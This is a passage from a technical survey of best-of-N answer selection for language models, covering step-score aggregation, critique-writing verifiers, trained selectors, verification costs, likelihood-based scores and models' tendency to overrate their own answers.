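|---|---|---|---|---|---|
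| A | 0.95, 0.40, 0.98 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 | **0.98** |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 6 | **0.70** | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 6 | 0.60 | **0.54** | 0.95 |

Each rule picks a different candidate. The minimum picks B, which has no very weak step. The product picks C, whose two strong steps make up for a middling one. The last-step rule picks A, which misreads the recipe in its second step but then correctly divides 48 by 16.

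The last-step rule fails here because the scores measure whether each step is correct on its own. If they measured the chance of reaching the right answer, A's final score would be low, since no later step repairs the misreading, and that score would be a sensible summary of the whole solution. The product treats step scores as independent probabilities and penalises length. Ten steps scored 0.95 each give 0.60, slightly less than the 0.61 from three steps scored 0.85 each. The minimum avoids this multiplication, but a single unfairly low score can cause a good solution to be rejected. Liu and colleagues report evidence that the best rule depends on how the reward model was built.

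A verifier that is good at finding errors is not necessarily good at selecting answers. Liu and colleagues tested six step-level reward models on a benchmark that asks for the first wrong step in a solution, then used each to choose among eight candidate answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. The best error-finder scored 77.1 on the benchmark, and another model scored 47.2. The lower-scoring model selected slightly better than the best error-finder when a Mistral model wrote the candidates (49.6% accuracy against 48.0%), but worse when a Qwen model wrote them (80.0% against 82.8%). The differences are small, but they suggest testing a verifier on the model whose answers it will score.

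### Verifiers that write a critique first

A language model can also write a critique of a candidate that ends with a verdict on whether the answer is correct. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) turn this verdict into a number by taking the probability of the token "Yes" at the end of the critique. Critiques vary from one sample to the next, so the researchers average this probability over several. If three critiques of one candidate end with probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, its score is 0.6.

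An ordinary language model can critique a solution and give a verdict when prompted, but training helps. Singhi and colleagues had small models write solutions to problems with known answers, then had GPT-4o critique them with access to the reference solutions, which made the critiques more accurate. They kept only critiques whose verdict matched the true label, balanced the numbers of "Yes" and "No" verdicts, and trained the small models to reproduce the text. The loss is again cross-entropy, now over every token of the critique and verdict. Because the filter checks only the verdict, a critique that rejects a wrong solution for a bad reason stays in the training data.

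Liu and colleagues collect comparisons between a verifier that writes critiques and one that only gives scores, both started from the same base model. The critiques helped in every case. On school mathematics with 16 candidates, accuracy was 93.4% with critiques and about 91% without. On physics questions with 32 candidates, accuracy was about 73% with critiques and 64% without, though neither verifier had trained on physics questions.

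The main weakness is that a model often misses errors in solutions to problems it could not solve itself. Liu and colleagues asked several models to judge solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models of 2025, judged 86.9% of them correctly, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged 56.6% correctly. However, the ability to solve problems is only loosely related to the ability to judge solutions. GPT-4o judged 75.3% of the solutions correctly although it solved only 11% to 13% of AIME problems.

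### One at a time or all together

Scoring each candidate separately takes N calls to the verifier and gives N numbers that a program can sort, store and reuse. The verifier must apply the same standard to each one without seeing the others.

Comparing candidates in pairs removes the need for a common scale, since the verifier only has to pick the better of two. But comparing every pair among 32 candidates takes 496 comparisons. A knockout tournament takes only 31, though its winner can depend on how the candidates are paired. Liu and colleagues also note that a verifier may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which leaves no overall winner, and that its choice may depend on which candidate comes first in the prompt. Running each comparison in both orders reduces the effect of position but doubles the computation.

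The verifier can instead process all the candidates in one prompt and pick the best, which lets it focus on where they differ. In the cookie problem, if some candidates count 12 cookies per batch and others 24, it could check that number against the question. Every candidate has to fit in the prompt, which limits N. The verifier also outputs only its choice, so there are no scores to compare with a threshold or use as vote weights.

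A verifier that reads the whole pool may also solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) examines this in multiple-choice questions about videos. If every candidate answers B or D and the verifier names A, which is correct, counting that as a successful selection would credit the verifier with an answer that wasn't in the pool, and measured accuracy could exceed coverage. The paper therefore counts a choice only if it is correct and some candidate gave it. One verifier named an answer from outside the pool in less than 9% of cases on every dataset, but this still inflated its measured accuracy.

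### Training a small model to select

Until recently, choosing well from a full list of candidates took a fairly large model. In February 2026, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-1.7B, with reinforcement learning to do this. They used a format called GenSelect, in which the prompt lists numbered solutions and the model reasons about them before giving the number of the best one. Because the model selects by number, it cannot return an answer that isn't on the list.

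The mathematics training set used 37,000 problems that the untrained model solved in fewer than half of its attempts. Each prompt contained 2 to 16 of that model's solutions, with at least one correct and no more than half correct. If the solutions had been all correct or all wrong, every choice would have received the same reward. A program had already graded each solution, so computing the reward only required looking up whether the chosen one was correct.

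They then tested the selector on pools of eight candidates. The table shows accuracy in percent on two 2025 mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Model that wrote the candidates | Competition | One draw | Majority vote | Selector before training | Selector after training | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME | 37.9 | 52.6 | 38.3 | 54.2 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 53.3 |
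| Qwen3-8B | AIME | 69.2 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 78.3 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT | 40.4 | 50.0 | 46.3 | 56.3 | 56.7 |

Before training, the small model was barely better than random at choosing among its own solutions. After training, it selected solutions about as well as the untrained Qwen3-8B, which is almost five times larger. It also worked on candidates from larger models, although it had trained only on solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

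The advantage over majority voting varies more. On AIME 2024 and 2025, with candidates from three models, the trained selector beat majority voting by 0.7 to 2.0 percentage points, which is less than one problem because each competition has only 30. On HMMT the lead was 5 to 11 points, or about two to three problems. With candidates from Qwen3-8B, the selector picked a correct solution almost every time the pool contained one.

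Selection improved accuracy less on code than on mathematics. A selector trained on programming problems raised accuracy from 33.5% for one draw to 36.8%, with coverage at 45.6%. The selector trained on mathematics did nearly as well on code, at 36.5%, but training on code helped much less with mathematics. A four-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to select answers did better than both on code, at 39.7%. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on code partly to mistakes in unit tests, which make the training reward noisy, and partly to the many things a judge of code must consider, such as edge cases and running time.

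### When only part of a response can be checked

Some responses can't be reliably judged as a whole but contain individual claims that someone could check. For example, a description of a medical scan might name the type of scan, the organ and the main finding. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a way to choose among candidates by checking such claims on a limited budget.

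The method extracts claims from the candidates and records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or does not address it. One check can then raise the scores of some candidates and lower those of others. Zhang and colleagues prove how much this can reduce the number of checks in an idealised case, where 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims and exactly one candidate is right. Six claim checks are certain to identify it, while checking whole candidates one by one takes 60 checks to reach a 95% chance of finding it.

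Each candidate starts with a score based on how often its answer occurs. After a check, the score s changes according to

logit(new s) = logit(old s) ± logit(κ), where logit(s) = log( s / (1 − s) )

The sign is plus for candidates that the result supports and minus for those that it contradicts. The number κ measures how well that type of check separates correct candidates from wrong ones, and a value of 0.5 means that it doesn't separate them at all. For example, one candidate places a shadow in the left lung and has a score of 0.6, another places it in the right lung and has a score of 0.4, and a check shows that the shadow is not in the left lung. If κ is 0.7, the scores become 0.39 and 0.61, so the second candidate is chosen instead of the first, but if κ is only 0.54, they become 0.56 and 0.44 and the first is still chosen.

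Before each check, the program estimates how much each available check would raise the top score on average, then divides that by the resources that check would use. A claim that all the leading candidates share is rarely worth checking, because the result would raise or lower all their scores together.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates per question and a larger vision-language model as the judge. The method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points, but the 95% interval included zero on two of the four sets. It clearly beat random claim checks on only one set, VQA-Med, where random checking did worse than majority voting. They estimated κ from the same data they used to test the method, which if anything favours the method.

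Unreliable checks explain much of this. When the judge assessed single claims by looking at the image, its verdicts were close to useless, with κ between 0.50 and 0.54. Its verdicts on whole responses were more informative, with κ between 0.61 and 0.72. Checking claims separately helps when each check is reliable. Coverage also limited the gains. On the hardest set, MedXpertQA, the vote failed on 1,333 questions, and for 706 of them none of the 16 candidates was correct.

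### What verification costs

A reward model that outputs only a score processes all the tokens of a candidate answer in one parallel pass. A verifier that writes a critique must also generate the critique one token at a time, and the critique can be longer than the answer.

Montgomery and colleagues measured both verifiers on AIME problems, with 32 candidates from a 32-billion-parameter model. The percentages are each verifier's compute relative to the compute used to generate the candidates.

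| Verification of 32 candidates | Computation | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring pass each, 1.5-billion-parameter model | 2% | 1.7 seconds (0.1%) |
| One critique each, 32-billion-parameter model | about 155% | not reported |
| Two critiques each, same model | about 310% | 57 minutes (about 240%) |

Part of this gap arises because one verifier is larger and takes about twenty times as much compute per token. In a more controlled comparison cited by Liu and colleagues, writing a critique took about five times as long as scoring. For critiques of about a thousand tokens, the ratio rises to a hundred or more.

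Whether critiques are worth their price depends on what else the same computation could buy. Singhi and colleagues count the cost of generating one candidate as 1. With S candidates, V critiques of each, and critiques λ times as long as a solution, the total is

cost = S · (1 + λV)

In their main experiment, λ was 2 and V went up to 32, so a fully checked candidate took 65 times as much computation as an unchecked one. Best-of-N with critiques matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many candidates, but it needed 8 times as much computation to do so. It needed 128 times as much computation to beat the best result from voting by 3.8%. Voting stopped improving at about 128 candidates, and critiques became the better use of extra computation only beyond that point. Critiques helped most on the hardest problems.

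Montgomery and colleagues found a similar crossover. Weighting votes by the small verifier's scores worked better than using two critiques per candidate at every compute budget below about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, roughly the compute needed to generate 35 candidates, and worse at larger budgets.

A verifier can also reduce computation by deciding when to stop drawing candidates. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an eight-billion-parameter model trained to explain its verdicts first scores two candidates, and the system draws more only if the model judges both wrong. With candidates from Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, this method reached 77% accuracy with 75% of the tokens that majority voting used.

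## Token probabilities and external verifiers compared

A likelihood score takes much less compute than an external verifier, but researchers disagree about how much better the verifier's choices are. Their experiments used different likelihood scores, verifiers of very different strength and, in one case, an unusually weak baseline.

### An experiment on questions with images

In December 2025, Ahmadpour and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on vision-language models. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, Mulberry and InternVL2.5) and three closed ones (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku). The questions came from MMMU (university-level problems in many subjects), MathVista (mathematics with charts and diagrams) and MMBench (mostly perception). Each model generated five candidate answers per question, following a prompt to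 describe the image, reason step by step and compare the options.

The likelihood score was the average token log-probability. The external verifier was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had to rate each response 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and output only that number. The published prompt has a slot for the response but none for the question or the image, so it is unclear how much of the problem the verifier received.

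The table shows accuracy on MMMU in percent. "One run" is a single response to the same step-by-step prompt. The closed models have no likelihood results because their interfaces did not provide token probabilities.

| Model that wrote the candidates | One run | Best-of-N by likelihood | Best-of-N by Gemini | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 38.1 | 42.4 | 47.1 | 45.2 |
| Mulberry | 39.0 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
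| InternVL2.5 | 45.2 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | – | 67.6 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.7 | – | 43.8 | 38.6 |

The verifier beat the likelihood score for all three open models, and Ahmadpour and colleagues conclude that external verification is more effective than a model's own confidence. But for Mulberry and InternVL2.5, both forms of best-of-N did worse than a single run. Picking an answer at random would match a single run on average, so either both scoring methods were worse than random for these two models or the differences are noise.

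Noise is a likely explanation. The paper gives no sample size, but most of the MMMU percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 210. For example, 47.1% would be 99 correct answers and 42.4% would be 89. With 210 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points.

Comparing two methods on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions where their results differ matter. Even so, the verifier's lead over likelihood was ten questions for Qwen2.5-VL and three for each of the other two models. Under a standard paired test (McNemar's exact test), a three-question lead is never significant, and a ten-question lead is significant only if the two methods got different results on 20 questions or fewer.

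Across the three open models, a single run got 257 of 630 answers right. Best-of-N did no better when it chose by average log-probability, with 252 right. With Gemini as the verifier, it got 268 right, no better than the 270 from majority voting.

### External or stronger

Gemini answered 61.4% of the MMMU questions correctly in one run, while the open models answered between 38% and 45%. A model that can solve a problem has an advantage in judging other models' answers to it, so the experiment mixed the effect of using a different model as the judge with the effect of using a stronger one. Another judge with about eight billion parameters would have helped to separate the two effects. Anyone with access to Gemini would do better to ask it the question directly, because its 61.4% is well above the 47.1% it achieved by choosing among Qwen2.5-VL's candidates.

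Ahmadpour and colleagues warn that a model may overrate its own responses, but they used Gemini as the verifier throughout, including for its own candidates, so Gemini's result is self-verification rather than external verification. On MMMU, Gemini answered 13 more questions correctly than in one run, and Claude 3 Haiku, also rated by Gemini, answered 15 more. On MathVista, Gemini gained only two questions from rating its own answers, while GPT-4o mini gained 14 from Gemini's ratings.

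The verifier may have performed worse because its rating scale was coarse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example in which four candidates have a true quality of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice between them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. With five candidates and only four possible ratings, Gemini had to give at least two candidates the same rating every time.

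### The other benchmarks

On MathVista, Ahmadpour and colleagues used no closed verifier for the open models, so best-of-N presumably scored answers by likelihood. It raised accuracy over a single run from 69.7% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 62.1% to 64.5% for Mulberry and from 63.0% to 66.4% for InternVL2.5. Majority voting did better, at 79.6%, 70.6% and 73.5% respectively. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 211 questions, so they are about as uncertain as the MMMU results.

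The MMBench results cover only Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini, and their category counts add up to 162 questions. Qwen2.5-VL answered 128 correctly in one run, 129 with best-of-N and 140 with a vote. Gemini answered 138, 137 and 139 correctly, respectively. Ahmadpour and colleagues attribute the small gains on this benchmark to perception errors, since lines of reasoning that start from the same misread image will share the mistake. Qwen2.5-VL's 12 extra correct answers from voting suggest that at least some of its errors varied between candidates.

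The team also tested two methods that do more than choose among finished responses. Beam search builds the reasoning in steps, and their version kept the two most promising partial responses after each step. When guided by token probabilities, it did worse than a single run in five of the six tests on open models. In self-refinement, the model criticises and rewrites its own answer up to three times. Self-refinement lowered accuracy in all six tests on open models but raised it in all four on closed models. The highest result was Gemini's on MathVista, which rose from 84.8% to 89.6%.

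### Self-certainty and trained reward models

Kang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on text, drawing up to 64 candidates per question from Llama-3.1-8B and averaging the results over five repetitions. They compared self-certainty, which measures how far the model's token distributions are from uniform, with perplexity, voting and two trained reward models. One reward model has seven billion parameters and scores the steps of mathematical solutions. The other has three billion and scores whole responses.

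The table gives accuracy in percent with 64 candidates. The code task asks the model to predict the output of a short Python program.

| Method | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Code output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate with a readable answer | 82.1 | 49.1 | 42.9 |
| Best-of-N by perplexity | 87.8 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Best-of-N by self-certainty | 88.9 | 56.7 | 45.8 |
| Best-of-N by whole-response reward model | 89.9 | not tested | 39.6 |
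| Best-of-N by step-level reward model | 95.2 | not tested | 48.6 |
| Majority vote | 91.0 | 63.4 | 50.4 |

The step-level reward model was clearly the best method on school mathematics. It is about the same size as the model that wrote the candidates, so greater size does not explain its advantage. Specialised training is a more likely reason, because on code it did worse than majority voting, though still better than self-certainty.

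An external verifier can do worse than taking the first readable answer. The smaller reward model did so on code, and its accuracy there fell from 42.0% with eight candidates to 39.6% with 64. Self-certainty improved on the first readable answer by 3 to 8 points on all three tasks, though it was not the best method on any of them.

Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible, for example when a model writes a whole program. On a set of programming problems, choosing among 64 candidates by self-certainty raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 18.1% for a single sample to 21.9%. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, from 52.1% to 55.4%.

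### PiCSAR and a weak baseline

Leang and colleagues report a smaller gap between token probabilities and reward models. Their score, PiCSAR, adds the log-likelihood of the reasoning to that of the final answer. They compared it with two of the top reward models on a public leaderboard, Skywork (eight billion parameters) and LMUnit (72 billion). The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the four models that wrote the candidates.

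| Scorer | MATH500, competition problems | GSM8K, school problems |
|---|---|---|
| PiCSAR | 64.5 | 90.9 |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 65.0 | 90.5 |
| LMUnit, 72 billion parameters | 65.7 | 91.6 |

PiCSAR is a score that needs no training. On mathematics, the largest reward model, which has 72 billion parameters, beat it in seven of eight pairings, but by only about one point on average.

Leang and colleagues also report large leads over majority voting, but their voting results are suspiciously low. With six candidates from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, the vote was correct 46.3% of the time, less often than greedy decoding. Kang and colleagues used the same model on the full set from which MATH500 comes, and found that a vote among eight candidates scored more than nine points higher than a single answer. The low results could arise if the program counted equivalent answers such as 1/2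 and 0.5 as different, which would split the vote for the correct answer, but the published details are not enough to tell whether that happened.

PiCSAR's improvement over a single draw is a fairer measure of its value. On the 2024 AIME competition, with six candidates per problem, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 47.8% for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from 49.4% to 61.1% for a distilled Qwen model. For Qwen3-8B it rose from 75.4% to 81.3%. These figures are averages over three runs, but the competition has only 30 problems.

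### Picking a candidate or weighting a vote

A score that does poorly at picking a single candidate can still improve a vote. Kang and colleagues ranked candidates by self-certainty and gave higher-ranked ones more weight in the vote. On competition mathematics with 64 candidates, this weighted vote was correct 64.1% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a plain vote and 56.7% for the single candidate with the highest self-certainty. The three methods ranked in the same order for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on medium-difficulty problems, at 88.1%, 87.6% and 84.1%.

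A single overrated response can decide the result of best-of-N, but a weighted vote usually sets it against the combined weight of many others. Weighting improves only slightly on a plain vote, and the gain depends on how strongly the scores affect the weights. With the strongest weighting that Kang and colleagues tested, accuracy on the same problems fell to 60.0%.

The DeepConf results of Fu and colleagues also come from filtered and weighted votes, not from best-of-N. Their strictest filter keeps only the most confident tenth of responses, so it relied on a large pool. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* notes that a tenth of the original 512 responses is about 51 votes. A tenth of the 128 responses in its own experiments is only about 13.

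Leang and colleagues also tested PiCSAR as a vote weight, but some of the results are impossible. For Qwen3-8B on one science benchmark, they report 36.5% accuracy for the weighted vote and 34.9% coverage. Accuracy can't exceed coverage, because a vote can't return a correct answer that no candidate gave, so these figures are not evidence for or against weighting.

Selection methods can also combine token probabilities with a reward model. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) compares selection methods on 32 candidates per question from Qwen3-4B, using the same step-level mathematics reward model as Kang and colleagues. The most accurate method on most benchmarks first removed responses with high entropy, where the language model's probabilities were spread over many possible tokens, and then weighted the remaining votes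 by the reward model's scores. Without the reward model, filtering by entropy before voting still generally beat a plain vote.

### Why the results differ

"Likelihood" covers several scores, and Ahmadpour and colleagues tested one of the weaker ones. Leang and colleagues tested the same score, the average log-probability of the reasoning, on hard science questions. When they increased the number of candidates from 6 to 16 or 32, its accuracy fell for all five standard models. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 22.1% to 18.4%, while greedy decoding scored 28.0%. With PiCSAR, accuracy rose for two models and fell less than with average log-probability for the other three.

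Kang and colleagues found a similar difference on competition mathematics. As the number of candidates rose from 8 to 64, accuracy fell from 53.3% to 52.0% when answers were selected by perplexity, but rose from 54.6% to 56.7% when they were selected by self-certainty. Perplexity ranks candidates in the same order as the average log-probability. The MMMU results are therefore weak evidence against token probabilities in general.

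The rule for combining scores may also have mattered. Ahmadpour and colleagues describe averaging the scores of candidates that share a final answer. When Kang and colleagues averaged self-certainty this way over 64 candidates, accuracy on competition mathematics was 32.9%, compared with 56.7% when they chose the single highest-scoring candidate.

Some scores also need long responses. DeepConf's usual window is 2,048 tokens, but the open models in the image experiments could write at most 1,024. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) reduced the window to 64 tokens for problems with shorter reasoning.

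PiCSAR's bias towards short text may explain part of its success on AIME. For the distilled Qwen model on the 2025 competition, wrong responses averaged 15,761 tokens and correct ones 5,651, so favouring short text would often have led to the right answer. Leang and colleagues also tested a length-normalised version on the 2024 competition, and the improvement over a single draw fell from 11.7 to 8.3 points for the distilled Qwen model and from 9.8 to 2.0 for the distilled Llama model. PiCSAR would not have this advantage on a task where correct responses are not shorter than wrong ones.

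Models also differ in how closely their probabilities track correctness. On MATH500, Leang and colleagues measured the gap between the average log-likelihoods of correct and wrong reasoning, in standard deviations. It was 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.52 for Qwen3-8B and 0.30 for Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning. Some of each gap reflects differences in difficulty between problems. PiCSAR improved the accuracy of Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning on these problems by only 0.2 points over a single draw.

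Likelihood scores also aren't comparable across models. Among the Qwen3 models that Leang and colleagues examined, the smallest had the highest confidence and the lowest accuracy. A program that pools candidates from several models therefore can't rank them by raw likelihood, but it can at least score them all with the same external verifier.

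## Why a model overrates its own answers

In self-verification, a model often scores its own wrong answers too high. This affects best-of-N only if it changes which candidate comes first.

### When a raised score changes the choice

Suppose a fair judge would give a correct candidate 0.8 and two wrong ones 0.6 and 0.4. If the model raises all three scores equally, the correct candidate still ranks first. If it adds 0.3 to the wrong ones only, the scores become 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, and best-of-N picks the wrong candidate with 0.9.

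Equal inflation can still do damage when a system compares scores with a fixed threshold or when candidates from another model join the pool. If the model adds 0.15 to all its scores, its better wrong candidate rises from 0.6 to 0.75 and beats a correct one from the other model with a fair score of 0.7. Scales with a maximum cause trouble too. If a model raises ratings of 8, 9 and 10 out of 10 by two points each, all three end up at 10 and the order disappears. (Noise alone also makes the winning score too high on average, even if the scorer has no bias.)

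### False positives and verifier gain

Many self-verification prompts ask only whether a candidate is correct. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, called *precision*, is then

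precision = p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR )

and the *verifier gain* is the improvement over taking a candidate at random:

verifier gain = precision − p

If 60 of 100 candidates are correct (p = 0.6), a verifier with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.95 accepts 57 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.2, it also accepts 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so precision is 57/65, or 0.88, a gain of 0.28 over p. With a false positive rate of 0.7, it accepts 28 wrong ones, so precision drops to 57/85, or 0.67, and the gain to 0.07.

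Drawing more candidates does not fix this. If a program picks at random among the accepted candidates, its probability of being correct equals the precision, whatever N is. With p = 0.6, eight draws give a coverage of 0.999, but a false positive rate of 0.7 keeps accuracy at 0.67.

Some algebra turns the gain into

verifier gain = p · (1 − p) · (TPR − FPR) / (share of candidates accepted)

The gain is zero if the verifier accepts wrong and correct candidates at the same rate, and negative if it accepts wrong ones at a higher rate. The gain also shrinks as p approaches 1, because there are few wrong candidates left to remove. A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, does not measure the gain. If 90% of candidates are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a gain of zero.

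### Checking its own answers and other models' answers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain and used it to study 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science and general knowledge. Each verifier reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The study compared how models verified their own answers, answers from other models in the same family (such as other sizes of Qwen3), and answers from other families.

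Gains were smallest when a model verified its own answers and largest when a model from a different family verified them. Among the 21 models with post-training (further training after learning to predict text), better problem-solvers were more accurate verifiers overall. But they also had higher false positive rates on their own answers and on those of other models in their family. On answers from other families, the false positive rate fell slightly as problem-solving ability rose. Self-verification gave minimal gains for Qwen3 and for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the strongest groups in the study.

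Post-training also increased the false positive rate and reduced the gain in self-verification for both Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, while raising their problem-solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% and 35.4%, respectively.

Lu and colleagues compute precision over a whole benchmark, so a verifier that only tells easy questions from hard ones can have a high calculated gain without helping on any single question. To check the calculated gains against measured ones, they ran all 144 pairings of 12 models, with one model drawing answers until the other accepted one, up to a limit of ten attempts. The calculated gains predicted the measured ones, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

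A model's own answers and other models' answers can also differ in quality, which weakens the comparison between them. When a strong model checks itself, it checks a strong model's answers, but its average over other families includes answers from much weaker models. Weaker models leave more errors to remove, and their errors may be easier to spot. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Mind the Gap* that, with the same verifier, filtering helps less as the model that wrote the answers gets stronger. Some of the advantage of checking other families may therefore come from those models being weaker.

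The similarity analysis helps to separate these effects. Lu and colleagues converted the solutions of 12 models into lists of numbers that represent their content, and measured how close each pair of models' solutions were on average. The more alike the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. The gain also fell with similarity across families. False positives still rose with similarity when the researchers measured it by the average log-probability that the verifier gives to the other model's text. They subtracted each answering model's average across all verifiers from this second measure, so differences in strength between the answering models can't easily explain the trend.

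Neither analysis included models checking their own answers, because that gives only one data point per model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) provides more direct evidence. On medical image questions, it found that all six verifiers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, after adjusting for the verifier, the answering model and the dataset.

### Scale and spontaneous checking

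The minimal gains of the strongest models seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that self-verification improves with scale. They drew 128 responses per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had each model judge its own responses, and measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only those it rated well. For a single question and a yes-or-no verdict, this rise is the same quantity as verifier gain. The smallest models gained nothing. For larger models, the gain relative to the remaining room for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute, at least when the model explained its judgement before giving a score.

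Lu and colleagues propose that newer reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from the DeepSeek group, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The latter two models did gain from self-verification.

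An invented example shows how an earlier check could make a later one look worse. Suppose a model's first attempts at 100 problems contain 40 errors. For 30 of these errors, each check has a 90% chance of catching the error, and the other 10 are never caught. If the model doesn't check while solving, it submits all 40 errors and the verification step catches 27, for a false positive rate of 0.33. If the model checks and repairs its work first, it submits only 13 errors, including the 10 it can't catch. The same verification step then catches about 3 of the 13, for a false positive rate of 0.79.

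This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of four model families that differ in many other ways. A keyword search also can't distinguish a real check from a habit of writing "wait".

The conflict comes partly from the choice of measure. Song and colleagues found the steady growth only in the relative gain, which is the improvement divided by the distance to perfect accuracy. Like Lu and colleagues, they found no such trend in the absolute gain. The two measures can move in opposite directions even if the verifier's error rates stay the same. The table uses a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.2 throughout.

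| Share of candidates correct | Precision | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

As the model gets better at the task, the absolute gain falls but the relative gain rises. The two studies also tested different kinds of model. Song and colleagues used only base models, which have had no post-training, and Lu and colleagues found that post-training made self-verification less useful.

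### The gap that causes an error can hide it

A model that has learned something false and uses it to answer a question will usually use it again when checking the answer. It therefore specifically overrates wrong answers based on that error, and may even mark correct answers as wrong.

Results for different types of task fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of general or scientific knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku only requires looking at each row, column and box, which is far less work than solving it, while checking the name of a capital city requires the same fact as naming it. Song and colleagues had also found that most models could not improve their answers to factual questions by checking them.

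*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model that leaned strongly towards accepting its own answers checked wrong answers that it had not produced. It gave a different answer in 75% of trials with a plausible wrong answer, 93% with an easy-to-spot one and 99% with an unrelated one. The model's leaning towards "correct" therefore depended on how hard the error was to see.

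If missing knowledge is the cause, a model should also be lenient towards other models' errors on the same hard questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this for *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to choose its own response over another model's. They took questions on which the judge's response was worse than a reference response and recorded the probability that the judge voted for its own. They then repeated the comparison with an equally unsuccessful response from a third model in place of the judge's. They counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference, since the second comparison doesn't include the judge's own response.

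When applied to four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In 44% of the experiments, the remaining bias was zero or negative.

The remainder varies between models. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. Three other language models decided which response to each request was better. The first column of numbers gives the judge's average probability of voting for its own response when that response was worse, and the second gives the difference from the control, in percentage points.

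| Judge | Votes for its own worse response (%) | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 billion | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 billion | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judges performed close to chance, whether the response they saw was their own or another model's. The larger judges chose their own worse response less often than the smallest did, but the largest judge chose the worse response only about half as often when it came from another model. Not knowing which response is better therefore explains the small judges' behaviour well, but explains the large judges' behaviour only partly.

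The control may also remove too much. If the third model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge would favour that model's response because it matches the judge's own answer, and the test would count this as general uncertainty. In best-of-N, a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts does the same harm whether the cause is general uncertainty or a bias toward its own answers.

### Judges favour familiar text

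A judge may also favor text to which it assigns high probability, which would usually include its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) studied this with 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. They had each of eight language models repeat the comparisons that involved its own responses.

GPT-4 showed the strongest bias. It agreed with people in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%) when they preferred its response, but in only 118 of 278 cases (42.5%) when they preferred the other response.

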